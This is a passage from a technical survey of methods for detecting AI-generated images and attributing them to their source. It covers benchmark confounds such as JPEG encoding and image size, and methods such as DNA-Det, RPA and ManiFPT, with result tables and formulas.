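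Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, show how much a detector's score can depend on the photographs in the test. They tested DIRE, which compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Their measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random generated image above a random photograph, for which chance is 50%. On DALL·E 2 images, DIRE scored 99.9% against compressed photographs from one collection but 44.7% against uncompressed ones from another. The DALL·E 2 images were the same size both times. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because DIRE averaged only 53.4% against a third collection whose photographs were also compressed.

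In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show in a controlled experiment how networks come to rely on JPEG settings. They trained networks to recognise objects, assigned each type of object one of 22 JPEG settings, and varied how often an image received its type's setting rather than a random one. As this link grew stronger, the networks' features revealed more about the JPEG settings, and also about resizing, which was unrelated to the labels. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images processed like the training set. A benchmark with the same confound in its training and test images would show only the rise in accuracy. A generator's native image size is usually an extreme case of such a link, because all of its images have that size.

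The latest evidence concerns detectors that nobody trains on generated images. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested two such methods on 800 photographs and 700 images from seven of GenImage's generators. Like Pandey's test, one method treats an image as generated if it changes little when it passes through an autoencoder. Zhou and Wang either resized each image's shorter side to 512 pixels and cropped it, or cropped it at native resolution:

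| Generator | AUROC after resizing to 512 | AUROC at native resolution |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (128 pixels) | 0.911 | 0.528 |
| Midjourney (1024 pixels) | 0.834 | 0.989 |

The BigGAN result is probably due to resizing, which enlarges its images fourfold, because smooth, enlarged images are easy to reconstruct. Pandey found that a detector of this kind wrongly flags many blurred photographs for the same reason. With only 100 images per generator, small differences mean little, but a gap of 0.38 is far too large to be chance.

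Zhou and Wang also found that one version of this method seemed to improve under heavy JPEG compression, from 0.740 to 0.762. When they first saved every image at JPEG quality 95, the improvement halved, and nearly all of what remained came from BigGAN. Saving at quality 95 changed the scores before heavy compression by at most 0.01, so the format bias distorted the conclusion about robustness much more than it distorted the headline score. This differs from Grommelt and colleagues' result, perhaps because Zhou and Wang's method isn't trained and so can't learn to use a bias. Most attribution classifiers are trained on the benchmark's images, so Grommelt and colleagues' warning applies to them more directly.

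### What carries over to attribution

In attribution, every class usually consists of generated images, so there is no gap between JPEG photographs and PNG generated images. That gap returns if the benchmark includes a class of real photographs, as the labels for ImageAttributionBench do. A similar gap arises if a commercial service delivers JPEG files while the researchers save the output of open models as PNG, or if some images come from the web.

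A JPEG grid is sometimes part of the generator's fingerprint rather than a confound. Corvi and colleagues found that some diffusion models learn to reproduce the grid from compressed training photographs. Researchers can tell a learned grid from one left by later compression only if they know how each file was made.

Image size confounds attribution as much as it confounds detection, and possibly more. Photographs come in many sizes, some of which match those of generated images, whereas two generators with different fixed sizes never overlap. A classifier may also reject a new generator as unknown only because its images are an unfamiliar size, which looks like successful open-set attribution. If the next new generator outputs 1024 × 1024 images, as most generators in ImageAttributionBench do, the classifier can no longer rely on size to reject it.

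The 11-point gain does not carry over to closed-set attribution, because it measures how well a detector applies the label "generated" to images from new generators, and closed-set attribution has no such shared label. Removing a size confound from an attribution benchmark would probably lower scores on that benchmark, where the confound helps the classifier, but make the classifier more reliable on images of other sizes.

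### Listing sizes and formats

The first check, which takes minutes, is to list the width, height, file format and JPEG quality of each generator's images and calculate $S/G$. Researchers should read these properties from the files rather than rely on the documentation. Pandey did this for Chameleon, a detection benchmark of images from the web, and found that all 14,863 photographs were exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images was. The benchmark's creators had said its images ranged from 720p to 4K, yet none of the photographs has a shorter side of at least 720 pixels.

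A list of image sizes and file formats can miss earlier processing. Grommelt and colleagues note that most of the photographs in ForenSynths, an older detection dataset, were JPEG files before its creators resized them to 256 × 256 and saved them as PNG. The files look uniform, but their pixels still contain traces of the earlier processing.

The second check is to train a classifier on the metadata alone and measure how often it identifies the right generator. This also takes little compute, because it needs no image network, and it can find combinations of properties that a person would overlook. On Chameleon, Pandey's classifiers separated the classes perfectly from width alone, while file format and JPEG settings were almost useless. For attribution, a score well above $S/G$ would mean that something besides image size is informative. File size is harder to interpret because it depends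 on the picture as well as the format. For example, a detailed street scene takes more bytes than a blue sky.

A high metadata score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that an image classifier uses it. In Pandey's tests on Chameleon, the detectors resized or cropped every image to a fixed square. Removing the size cue lowered their scores by at most about 4 points, even though the benchmark could be solved from width alone.

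### Matching sizes and encoding

The third check is to make the files alike, then retrain and retest. Encoding is the easier part if lossless originals exist, because researchers can save every image the same way. If one generator's images are available only as JPEG files, recompressing everything isn't quite fair, because it compresses those images twice and the others once. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this by compressing only the lossless images, matching the quality of the existing JPEG files.

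Sizes are harder to match. Resizing every image to 256 × 256 makes the dimensions equal, but images of different original sizes are scaled by different factors, which leaves different resampling traces. Cropping leaves objects at different scales. Pandey found the same problem in Synthbuster, a detection dataset whose photographs are several times larger than most of its generated images. Shrinking the photographs to match put one detector 4.4 points ahead of another, while cropping them put it 9.7 points behind. Researchers should therefore report results for both methods, but even good scores on both wouldn't rule out a shortcut, because a classifier could use resampling traces in the resized images and object scales in the cropped ones.

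Resizing all images to the same size can also erase real fingerprints. Shrinking a 1024-pixel image to 256 pixels removes everything above 1/8 of a cycle per pixel, apart from any aliasing. The fine detail that Livne and colleagues transplanted to change their classifier's answers was all above 1/4 of a cycle per pixel, so none of it would survive a resize without aliasing. Mou and colleagues still saw scores above 97% after resizing their images to 256 × 256, so some useful evidence survives. It may include coarser traces and visual style. Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024), in *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, found that altering high frequencies only slightly reduced the accuracy of their 13-way classifier.

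If accuracy falls after matching, the cause could be either the loss of the shortcut or damage to the fingerprint. Pandey separated the two on Chameleon with a control set. The control images were resized and JPEG-compressed as much as the matched images but kept their own proportions, so the shortcut remained. The detection rate of one detector, SimLBR, fell from 84.0% on the original images to 75.8% on the matched ones. Resizing and compression accounted for 5.8 points of the loss and the shortcut for only 2.4, some of which may come from the cropping that the matched images also needed.

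An attribution study could do something similar by shrinking every image to 256 pixels and enlarging a copy back to its native size. Both versions would have lost the same detail, but only the enlarged one would reveal the native size directly. This would require an extra set of images and another round of training.

### Testing within one size, and one model at several sizes

The fourth check avoids resizing by using only generators with the same native size. Livne and colleagues' patch-size experiment on DRAGON, in which RPA scored 98.6%, is the best direct evidence that attribution can work without size cues. All 20 generators happened to share a native size, so a rule based only on size would have scored 5%. Object scale couldn't have helped systematically either, because every generator received the same prompts.

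Comparing only generators that share an image size needs no new images, but it discards some generators. ImageAttributionBench would keep 23 of its 31, while GenImage would split into two groups of three, plus two generators that match no others. The groups may also be unusually hard or easy. GenImage's 512-pixel group contains only Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, so a low score could reflect how closely related they are. Most importantly, success within one size doesn't show that the classifier would recognise the same generators at another size.

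The fifth check tests directly whether a classifier relies on image size, by generating images of several sizes from the same weights. A simple version uses two models, A and B, at two sizes. Researchers train a classifier on A's small images and B's large ones, then test it on A's large images and B's small ones. A classifier that uses only the fingerprint should get nearly everything right, one that uses only size would get everything wrong, and random guessing would score 50%.

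Attribution may work across resolutions if images are kept at their native size. A decoder's enlargement factor fixes the position of its spectral peaks, and this factor is the same whether the output is 512 or 1024 pixels wide. But after both outputs are resized to 256 pixels, the peaks are in different places or gone.

This check takes the most resources. Testing 20 generators at four sizes, with 1,000 images each per size, would require 80,000 images. Many GANs can't be tested this way because each set of weights produces only one size, and commercial services may offer only a few. A model may also produce worse images at sizes it wasn't trained on, which gives the classifier another cue. All other settings should stay the same across sizes, because classifiers are sensitive to them. Xu and colleagues could identify with over 98% accuracy which of ten random seeds had produced an image,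 and could identify the number of denoising steps more often than chance. Changing the size also changes the shape of the starting noise, so reusing a seed doesn't reproduce the same picture. Researchers should therefore use many seeds at each size.

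## Testing on new versions of a known architecture

Architecture and weights remain confounded even when every image in a benchmark has the same size and format. This matters most when someone downloads the code for a known architecture and trains a model privately. The investigator then has no images from that model to train an attribution model on, so only traces of the architecture will help.

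### Holding the architecture fixed

To find out which traces a classifier uses, researchers can train it on one model per architecture, then test it on other models with the same architectures but different weights. An answer is right if it names the architecture. Yang and colleagues introduced this test in 2022, along with DNA-Det, a method designed to pass it. They used four GAN designs (ProGAN, MMDGAN, SNGAN and InfoMaxGAN) and a fifth class of real photographs, and changed one part of the GANs' training at a time:

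| Test | What changes | Models in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-seed | The random seed | Nine ProGANs with new seeds |
| Cross-loss | The loss function, which training minimises | CramerGAN, which has MMDGAN's generator design, and SSGAN, which has InfoMaxGAN's |
| Cross-finetune | Further training on new data | All four GANs, after more training on older people's faces or on sofas |
| Cross-dataset | The entire training set | All four GANs, trained on bedrooms instead of faces or the reverse |

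All the images are 128 × 128 pixels, so the classifiers can't use image size to attribute them. Yang and colleagues ran the tests once with classifiers trained on images from face GANs and once with classifiers trained on images from bedroom GANs.

The four tests vary in difficulty. The cross-seed test lists only ProGAN models, so a classifier biased towards "ProGAN" would do well on it, and the cross-loss test covers only two of the five classes. The cross-dataset test covers all five, including real photographs of the new subject, so random guessing would score about 20%. But switching from faces to bedrooms changes the subject matter as well as the weights, so a classifier could fail for either reason.

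### Where the two kinds of trace appear

Yang and colleagues first looked for a property that distinguishes architecture traces from weight traces. Convolution, upsampling and normalisation layers apply the same operation at every point of an image, so the team expected the architecture to leave the same trace everywhere.

To test this, they enlarged each 128-pixel face to 512 pixels and cut it into a 4 × 4 grid of patches. They trained a classifier on patches from one grid position only, then tested it on patches from all 16. They did this for two four-class tasks, where chance accuracy is 25%. One task used four GANs with different architectures, and the other used four ProGANs that differed only in their random seed.

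The architecture classifiers were over 70% accurate at nearly every position, and usually over 80%. The seed classifiers depended much more on position. Those trained on one of the eight patches in the middle two rows scored over 90% there, but 10 to 40 points less elsewhere. Yang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a network pre-trained to detect subtle, image-wide traces, in case the first network had been too weak to find them. Architecture accuracy rose above 90% at almost every position, but a seed classifier trained at position 11 scored 99% there and only around 50% at many other positions.

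They concluded that the traces found at every position probably come from the architecture. The argument is indirect, because the four GANs with different architectures also had different weights. An accuracy of 50% is twice chance, so the weights must leave some trace that carries over between positions. A given grid position also shows roughly the same part of the face in every image, so a seed classifier may have learned how each ProGAN renders a feature such as a cheek, and failed at positions that show other features. Repeating the experiment on bedrooms, where objects have no fixed place, would help distinguish these explanations.

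Weight traces of related models can be learned from patches across the image, even if a classifier trained at one position doesn't transfer well to another. RPA, from Livne and colleagues, trains on patches from all positions and scores 91.9% on DRAGON from a single patch. A classifier that couldn't tell SDXL and its six derivatives apart would score at most 19/25, or 76%, so RPA can distinguish at least some of them.

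### How DNA-Det learns to ignore weights

Yang and colleagues train DNA-Det, a small convolutional network, in two steps. They first alter ordinary photographs by compression, blurring, resampling or adding noise at various settings, and train the network to identify which of the 170 resulting types of alteration was used. Blurring resembles convolution, and resampling resembles a generator's upsampling layers, so this task should teach the network to detect the kinds of trace that an architecture leaves. Each alteration also affects the whole image in the same way, which makes the network less likely to rely on eyes or mouths. They then train the network, starting from these weights, to identify GAN architectures.

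Both steps use patchwise contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar internal representations to patches of the same class and different ones to patches of different classes. The network turns each patch $i$ into a list of numbers $z_i$, scaled to length 1. Let $P(i)$ be the other patches in the batch with the same label as $i$, and $A(i)$ all the other patches. The product $s_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$ measures how similar patches $i$ and $j$ are. The loss for patch $i$ is

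$$\ell_i = \ln\Big(\sum_{j \in A(i)} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}\Big) - \frac{1}{\tau\,|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} s_{ij},$$

and the contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ is the sum of $\ell_i$ over all patches. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and patch $i$ is compared with one patch of its own class and one of another. If both are equally similar to it, the loss for that patch is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is only about 0.0003. The full training objective adds an ordinary classification loss, $L = w_1 L_{\text{con}} + w_2 L_{\text{ce}}$, and adjusts the two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ automatically.

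Two patches with the same label may show an eye and a piece of background, so the network has to use something that both contain to give them similar representations. But the loss has no term that makes the network ignore traces of a generator's weights. In the main experiments, the training set has only one model per architecture, so it never includes images from two sets of weights under the same label. The method therefore relies on the finding that weight traces vary across the image more than architecture traces do.

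### Results of the cross-tests

Yang and colleagues compared DNA-Det with three earlier methods and with its own network trained in the ordinary way. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy (%) of classifiers trained on face GANs, and the second is for those trained on bedroom GANs:

| Method | Same models | New seed | New loss | Fine-tuned | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged residuals (Marra and colleagues) | 90.6 / 66.3 | 20.7 / 30.5 | 29.3 / 35.2 | 48.9 / 53.6 | 21.3 / 24.1 |
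| Frequency-based classifier | 99.5 / 99.5 | 86.0 / 82.8 | 92.5 / 76.3 | 52.2 / 74.6 | 47.1 / 53.4 |
| Yu and colleagues' network | 98.9 / 99.3 | 83.5 / 88.7 | 87.1 / 89.3 | 35.2 / 35.2 | 38.5 / 21.9 |
| DNA-Det's network, ordinary training | 99.9 / 100 | 94.2 / 72.7 | 62.9 / 74.8 | 45.8 / 38.5 | 33.0 / 21.7 |
| DNA-Det | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.5 / 99.9 | 97.7 / 97.5 | 95.0 / 83.5 |

Most of these methods score about equally well in the first column, but their scores in the last column differ by up to 62 points. After training on images from bedroom GANs, Yu and colleagues' network identified the architecture of face GANs about as accurately as random guessing would. Yang and colleagues mapped which parts of a face influenced this network most and found that they were areas such as the eyes and mouth. That would explain why the network did better on new seeds, which leave the subject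 matter unchanged, than on new datasets.

Most of DNA-Det's advantage comes from contrastive learning. Without it, accuracy on new datasets fell from 95.0% to 53.0% for faces and from 83.5% to 49.7% for bedrooms, whereas leaving out pre-training lowered it by only 5.0 and 2.4 points. Adding contrastive learning to Yu and colleagues' network raised its accuracy on new datasets to 90.5% and 81.1%, so the training method mattered much more there than the choice of network. This wasn't true for the fine-tuned face GANs, where Yu and colleagues' network reached only 57.5% even with both contrastive learning and pre-training, compared with 97.7% for DNA-Det. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

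DNA-Det's 95.0% may be somewhat optimistic. It depends on enlarging images to 512 pixels and training on 64-pixel patches, which Yang and colleagues report as the best combination they tried on the cross-dataset test itself. Similar combinations scored between 79% and 91%. If they used these scores to choose the settings, the test was not entirely independent of the method. The 83.5% for bedrooms is probably a safer estimate.

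The remaining errors offer some evidence about what makes up an architecture trace. DNA-Det tended to confuse SNGAN with InfoMaxGAN, which has the same type of building block but a different upsampling method, and with ProGAN, which has the same upsampling method but different blocks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes recognises individual components instead of the whole design. But MMDGAN shares as many listed components with SNGAN as InfoMaxGAN does, and they don't report that the network often confused MMDGAN with SNGAN. Perhaps MMDGAN's upsampling method, which rearranges channels into pixels instead of copying or blending neighbouring values, leaves an unusually distinctive trace, but this is hard to settle with only four architectures.

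Yang and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 59 GANs from ten architectures. On models that generate subjects not used in training, DNA-Det scored 92.9% and Yu and colleagues' network 53.2%. DNA-Det's average F1 score, which counts every class equally, was lower at 83.5%, so it must have done much worse on some classes than on others. Image size also weakens this evidence. The GANs output images of 128, 256 or 1024 pixels, and Yang and colleagues labelled each size of a design as a separate architecture. They resized all the images to 128 pixels first, but a classifier that recognised the resampling traces could still narrow ten architectures down to four or fewer. All of these tests used GANs. Mou and colleagues retested DNA-Det on newer generators and new subjects in 2026.

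### Telling fine-tunes of one architecture apart

Sometimes an investigator wants to identify the specific weights, not just the architecture. Many people publish fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and the maker of one may want to know whether an image came from that model or from a rival with the same architecture. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (Dayal, Garg and Sen, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this task, IntrAA-SD. It contains 140,000 images from SDXL and nine fine-tunes, of which three specialise in anime, three in other stylised images and three in photorealistic ones.

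Dayal and colleagues gave all ten models the same prompts and ran them with the same sampling method, 25 denoising steps and the same guidance strength, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. They saved every image at 1024 × 1024 pixels and JPEG quality 95. A classifier therefore can't succeed by recognising different settings, a possibility Livne and colleagues couldn't rule out for their benchmarks. But identical settings don't suit every model equally well. One fine-tune, DreamShaper, is a "turbo" version, designed to run in only a few steps, so running it for 25 may leave artifacts that make it easier to recognise.

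The classifier uses a frozen CLIP network to summarise the image's style and DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without text, to look for finer traces. Dayal and colleagues adapt DINOv2 to the task by training a small number of added weights. Four small networks then process DINOv2's output, and the style summary determines how much each contributes.

Dayal and colleagues tested the classifier on two sets of prompts. The in-domain prompts are new but come from the 15 categories used in training, such as portraits, landscapes and repetitive patterns. The out-of-domain prompts come from 20 other categories, including deliberately awkward ones such as blank images, medical scans and requests for flat cartoon characters from photorealistic models. The table shows accuracy on both sets. Random guessing would score 10%. Dayal and colleagues trained the other methods on the same images.

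| Method | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based classifier | 25.0% | 23.2% |
| UnivFD (frozen CLIP features) | 44.7% | 42.8% |
| DE-FAKE | 75.4% | 51.9% |
| CNNDetect (convolutional network) | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| NPR (traces of upsampling between neighbouring pixels) | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Dayal and colleagues' method | 99.0% | 88.6% |

The drop in the last row is uneven, with out-of-domain accuracy at 99.0% for DreamShaper but 70.5% for Juggernaut. In a confusion matrix with 1,000 images per model, the classifier attributed 149 Juggernaut images to RealVis, another photorealistic fine-tune, and 87 RealVis images to Juggernaut. The matrix implies an average accuracy of 89.2% rather than the published 88.6%, and the dataset has 2,000 out-of-domain images per model, so it isn't clear which images the published figure covers.

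A more serious problem is that fine-tuning usually aims to change a model's style. A simple classifier using only the frozen CLIP features reached 87.6% on in-domain prompts, so style alone could account for most of the 99.0%. The adapted DINOv2 features reached 98.5% without CLIP, but DINOv2 can recognise style and content too, so the extra 11 points may not come from low-level traces. Dayal and colleagues report these two variants only for in-domain prompts. Testing the CLIP-only classifier on out-of-domain prompts would show how much of the 88.6% it could match.

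Other prompt collections also lowered accuracy. The classifier scored 84.6% on images generated from ImageNet captions and 86.0% on images generated from COCO captions. When trained on images from COCO captions and tested on images from IntrAA-SD's in-domain prompts, it scored 76.2%. If the classifier relied only on traces of each model's weights, changing the prompts should have affected accuracy less.

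### Why a score must state its label level

DNA-Det and IntrAA-SD favor classifiers with opposite properties. A classifier whose features depend only on the architecture would correctly identify the architecture of every SDXL fine-tune, including ones released after the classifier was trained. But it could not distinguish Juggernaut's images from RealVis's, so it would score about 10% on IntrAA-SD, which is chance. A classifier whose features depend strongly on the exact weights could score 100% on IntrAA-SD, but a new seed or further fine-tuning might move a model's images far enough in the classifier's feature space to resemble another architecture's. This is roughly what happened to the ordinary classifiers in Yang and colleagues' tests.

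A single network can identify both the architecture and the fine-tune, for example by predicting the architecture first. But training a network to give the same answer for different weights doesn't encourage it to keep the information that distinguishes them. Dayal and colleagues describe the methods they compared as designed for architecture-level attribution, but they didn't include DNA-Det, and UnivFD, NPR and CNNDetect were originally built as detectors. Their results therefore don't show how much a method trained to ignore differences in weights would lose.

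Published scores also use much coarser labels. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026), which introduced the LIDA method, reports one test with only three groups of generators: diffusion models, GANs and others. Confusing Stable Diffusion with Midjourney doesn't lower the score in such a test, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a method could identify an architecture or a fine-tune.

### Families that emerge without labels

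The features of a network trained to tell exact models apart can still reflect similarities between those models. After training RPA to separate 27 OpenFake generators, Livne and colleagues checked whether its features also reflected the generators' ancestry, although they had never given it that information. For each generator, they averaged the 1,024 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer over the generator's test images. They then built a family tree by repeatedly merging the two most similar generators or groups.

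The tree largely matches what developers have published about these models. The five SDXL variants form a tight group. Seven of the eight models that Livne and colleagues count as the Flux family also group together, including Mystic, Chroma and HiDream. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is separate from the older Stable Diffusion models, which is correct because its developers trained it from scratch with a different architecture and a new autoencoder.

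The model outside its family is Flux 1.1 Pro, a commercial generator. Livne and colleagues don't explain why it falls outside. It may have a different decoder, or the service may process its images before delivering them. The family count is slightly uncertain because their supplement names nine Flux-family generators.

They give a cophenetic correlation of 0.910 for the tree. This compares the distance between every two generators' features with the height at which the tree joins them. A value of 1 would mean that the tree preserves the relative distances perfectly. The correlation measures how well the tree summarises RPA's features, not how well it matches the models' real ancestry, so a tree that grouped the generators by image size could also score 0.910.

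Livne and colleagues also rebuilt the tree 1,000 times from random resamples of the test images, and 21 of its 26 branches appeared in at least 95% of the rebuilds. The tree therefore doesn't depend much on which images they used, but this test can't rule out a confound that affects all of a generator's images. OpenFake's prompts and image sizes vary between generators, so repeating the analysis on DRAGON, where all generators received the same prompts, would be a useful check. The match between the tree and documented ancestry is currently judged by inspection, so a score that measured it would also help.

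### Architecture or a shared decoder

Even if the tree reflects real ancestry, it doesn't show that RPA identifies architectures. Fine-tunes of SDXL share its architecture, but they also share many of its weights and often its exact decoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 differs from its predecessors in both architecture and decoder, so neither case shows whether the architecture or the decoder determines the grouping.

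HiDream is more informative because it reuses Flux's autoencoder but isn't a fine-tune of Flux. It falls among the Flux models, which suggests that a shared decoder can be enough to make generators group together. But RPA must also use other traces to separate the DRAGON generators that share an autoencoder.

Pandey's autoencoder test cannot tell Stable Diffusion 1.3 from 1.4 because they have the same decoder. It almost always separates both from Stable Diffusion 2, whose decoder has the same design but retrained weights.

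This decoder trace therefore depends on the decoder's weights rather than its architecture. It would survive the usual kind of fine-tuning, which doesn't change the decoder, but could disappear if the decoder were retrained with the same architecture. Other decoder traces are less fragile. For example, the position of the spectral peaks depends on the enlargement factor, which retraining doesn't change.

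Methods that rely on the decoder have a corresponding weakness when models share an autoencoder. *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) points out that finding the right decoder would be enough to identify the model if every model had its own autoencoder. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* tests a decoder-based method on seven latent generators. With reference images from all seven, the method identifies the right generator for 99.8% of unprocessed images. But the paper warns that decoder evidence alone can't reliably separate models whose autoencoders are the same or highly compatible.

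Decoders may also affect the IntrAA-SD results. Dayal and colleagues don't say which of SDXL's two official autoencoder releases each fine-tune contains. If they don't all contain the same one, a classifier could separate the two groups by their decoders, without recognising anything that fine-tuning changed in the rest of the model.

To separate the effects of architecture and decoder, a benchmark needs pairs of generators in all four combinations:

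| | Same decoder weights | Different decoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Same architecture** | SDXL and a fine-tune that keeps its decoder | SDXL with each of its two official autoencoders |
| **Different architecture** | Flux and HiDream | SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 |

The top-right combination is easy to produce. Researchers can generate one set of latent codes with SDXL and turn each into pixels twice, once with each decoder. The two sets would have the same content, size and settings, so any difference in a classifier's outputs would have to come from the decoder. If RPA placed the two sets further apart than it places Flux and HiDream, that would be strong evidence that its families reflect decoders more than architectures. Neither Livne and colleagues nor Pandey ran this experiment.

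Yang and colleagues' GANs avoid the problem because they have no separate decoder that a new version could reuse. Training one from a new seed changes the weights of every layer, including those that enlarge the image. DNA-Det's success on new seeds and datasets is therefore better evidence for an architecture trace than RPA's family tree. For an equivalent test on a latent diffusion model, researchers would have to retrain both the autoencoder and the network that produces the latent codes. That would take far more computation than retraining a 128-pixel GAN, but they could begin by retraining only the decoder.

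## Testing on generators trained on different data

Retraining a known architecture on new data changes its weights and usually the subject matter of its images. DNA-Det's cross-dataset test covered this case for four GANs. Song and colleagues built a much larger version of the test, along with ManiFPT, an attribution method whose definition of the fingerprint should make it less dependent on the training data.

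Researchers first train a classifier to distinguish several generators trained on the same dataset, such as CelebA-HQ. They then test it on images from generators trained on another dataset, such as FFHQ. As in DNA-Det's test, the correct label is the generator's architecture. For example, the classifier should label an image from an FFHQ-trained StyleGAN2 "StyleGAN2", even though the only StyleGAN2 images it saw in training came from the CelebA-HQ version.

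### Four benchmarks, each with one training set

To stop the subject matter from revealing the generator, Song and AbdAlmageed (2022), in *Learning Robust Representations Of Generative Models Using Set-Based Artificial Fingerprints*, used only generators trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and prepared the photographs identically for all of them. Song and colleagues later applied the same rule to four benchmarks:

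| | GM-CIFAR10 | GM-CelebA | GM-CHQ | GM-FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CelebA (faces) | CelebA-HQ (faces) | FFHQ (faces) |
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 256 × 256 | 256 × 256 |
| GANs | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| VAEs | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Flow models | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Diffusion models | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| All generators | 12 | 13 | 17 | 8 |

The VAEs in this table generate whole images on their own, not as the decoder of a larger system. Flow models turn noise into an image through a series of reversible steps. Each generator supplied 100,000 images, and each benchmark has an extra class for real photographs.

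### The fingerprint as a distance from real images

ManiFPT starts from the idea that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. This part is called the data manifold, $\mathcal{M}$. An imperfect generator produces images that lie slightly off it. Song and colleagues define the artifact in a generated image $x_G$ as its difference from the nearest point on the manifold:

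$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{M}} d(x_G, x), \qquad a(x_G) = x_G - x^*.$$

The fingerprint of a generator $G$ is the set of all its artifacts, $F_G = \{a(x) : x \in S_G\}$, where $S_G$ contains every image that $G$ can produce.

The full manifold is unavailable, so ManiFPT uses the real photographs from the generators' training set instead. For each generated image, it finds the nearest photograph, subtracts it, and passes the difference to a ResNet-50 classifier. Its four variants measure distance in raw pixels (RGB), the frequency spectrum (FREQ), the features of a network trained on labelled photographs (SL), or the features of a network trained without labels (SSL).

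A two-dimensional example shows why subtraction might help. Suppose each image is a point (horizontal position, height), and the photographs in dataset A all have height 0. Images from generator 1 always have height 0.3, and images from generator 2 always have height −0.2. If the nearest photograph to a generator 1 image at (2, 0.3) is at (2, 0), the image's artifact is (0, 0.3). Every image from generator 2 has the artifact (0, −0.2). A classifier trained on the raw points could learn that a positive height means generator 1.

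Now someone retrains both generators on dataset B, whose photographs lie at height 5. Their images lie at heights 5.3 and 4.8, so the raw-height rule attributes all of them to generator 1. Subtracting the nearest photograph in B from each image still gives the artifacts (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.2), so a rule based on the sign of the vertical component works. Song and colleagues describe this effect as "subtracting away" the fingerprint's dependence on the training data.

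The example depends on three conditions that may not hold for real images. First, each generator must make the same error on both datasets. If the photographs in B lay along a vertical line, the generators' errors would be to the left or right of it, and a rule about vertical errors would be useless.

The second is that the subtracted photographs come from the right dataset. Subtracting A's photographs from images of the retrained generators gives (0, 5.3) and (0, 4.8), which brings back the original mistake. An investigator would therefore need photographs like the ones the unknown model was trained on, and might not have them if the model was trained privately. Neither Song and colleagues' paper nor the later Riemannian version specifies which photographs were subtracted in the cross-dataset tests.

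Finally, the example has a photograph exactly above or below every image. If A had photographs only at whole-number positions, an image at (2.4, 0.3) would have the artifact (0.4, 0.3), and the larger component, 0.4, would be content. Real photographs are far sparser than this. The photograph nearest to a generated face will usually show someone else, so the difference between them still contains much of both faces.

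Under this definition, if all of a generator's images lie on the manifold, every artifact is zero. Song and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the generator having perfect precision, where precision is a standard measure of how many generated images fall within the range of real ones. The artifacts would also all be zero for a generator that only copied its training photographs, so the definition couldn't distinguish two such generators, even if they copied different photographs.

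### The Riemannian version

Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, keep the subtraction but find the point to subtract differently. Straight-line distance can be misleading when the data lie on a curved surface, just as the length of a straight tunnel between two cities would understate the distance by road. Riemannian geometry instead measures distances along the surface.

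The method first trains a VAE on the real photographs. Its decoder maps each latent code $z$ to a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for each pixel value.

It then uses the decoder to measure distance between latent codes. A Jacobian matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each latent number changes slightly. Song and Itti combine the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation into the pullback metric:

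$$g = J_\mu^T J_\mu + J_\sigma^T J_\sigma.$$

A small step $v$ in the latent space has length $\sqrt{v^T g v}$. For example, suppose $\sigma$ is constant, and changing the first latent number by 0.1 moves the pixels by 5 units, while changing the second by 0.1 moves them by only 1. Both steps have length 0.1 in latent coordinates, but their lengths under the metric are 5 and 1. Adding up the lengths of such steps gives the length of a path, and the geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

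The reference point for a generated image is the Riemannian centre of mass of its $k$ nearest real photographs. With squared distances, this is the point with the smallest total squared geodesic distance to those photographs. The method searches for it by starting at a random real photograph and moving step by step in the direction that reduces the total fastest. As before, the artifact is the generated image minus the reference point, and a ResNet-50 classifies it.

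A circle of radius 1 shows the advantage over ordinary averaging. The ordinary average of two points on it, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is (0.5, 0.5), which lies about 0.29 inside the circle. Their centre of mass measured along the circle is about (0.71, 0.71), which lies on it. Subtracting the ordinary average would therefore add an error of up to 0.29 to the artifact. Song and Itti test this advantage by comparing a version of their method that uses Euclidean (straight-line) distances with one that uses geodesic distances.

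The quality of the VAE still limits the geodesic version, because the shortest path between two codes may not pass through realistic images if the VAE represents the photographs poorly. The VAE also depends on the dataset, so it is still unclear which photographs to use for a new generator.

### Measuring how well fingerprints separate

Besides accuracy, both papers report the Fréchet distance ratio, which compares the distance between generators with the variation within each. The Fréchet distance treats each set of features as a bell curve. For a single feature with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, its squared form is $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$. Song and colleagues average the distance over all pairs of classes, then divide by the average distance between two random halves of the same class:

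$$\text{FDR} = \frac{\text{average distance between classes}}{\text{average distance between halves of one class}}.$$

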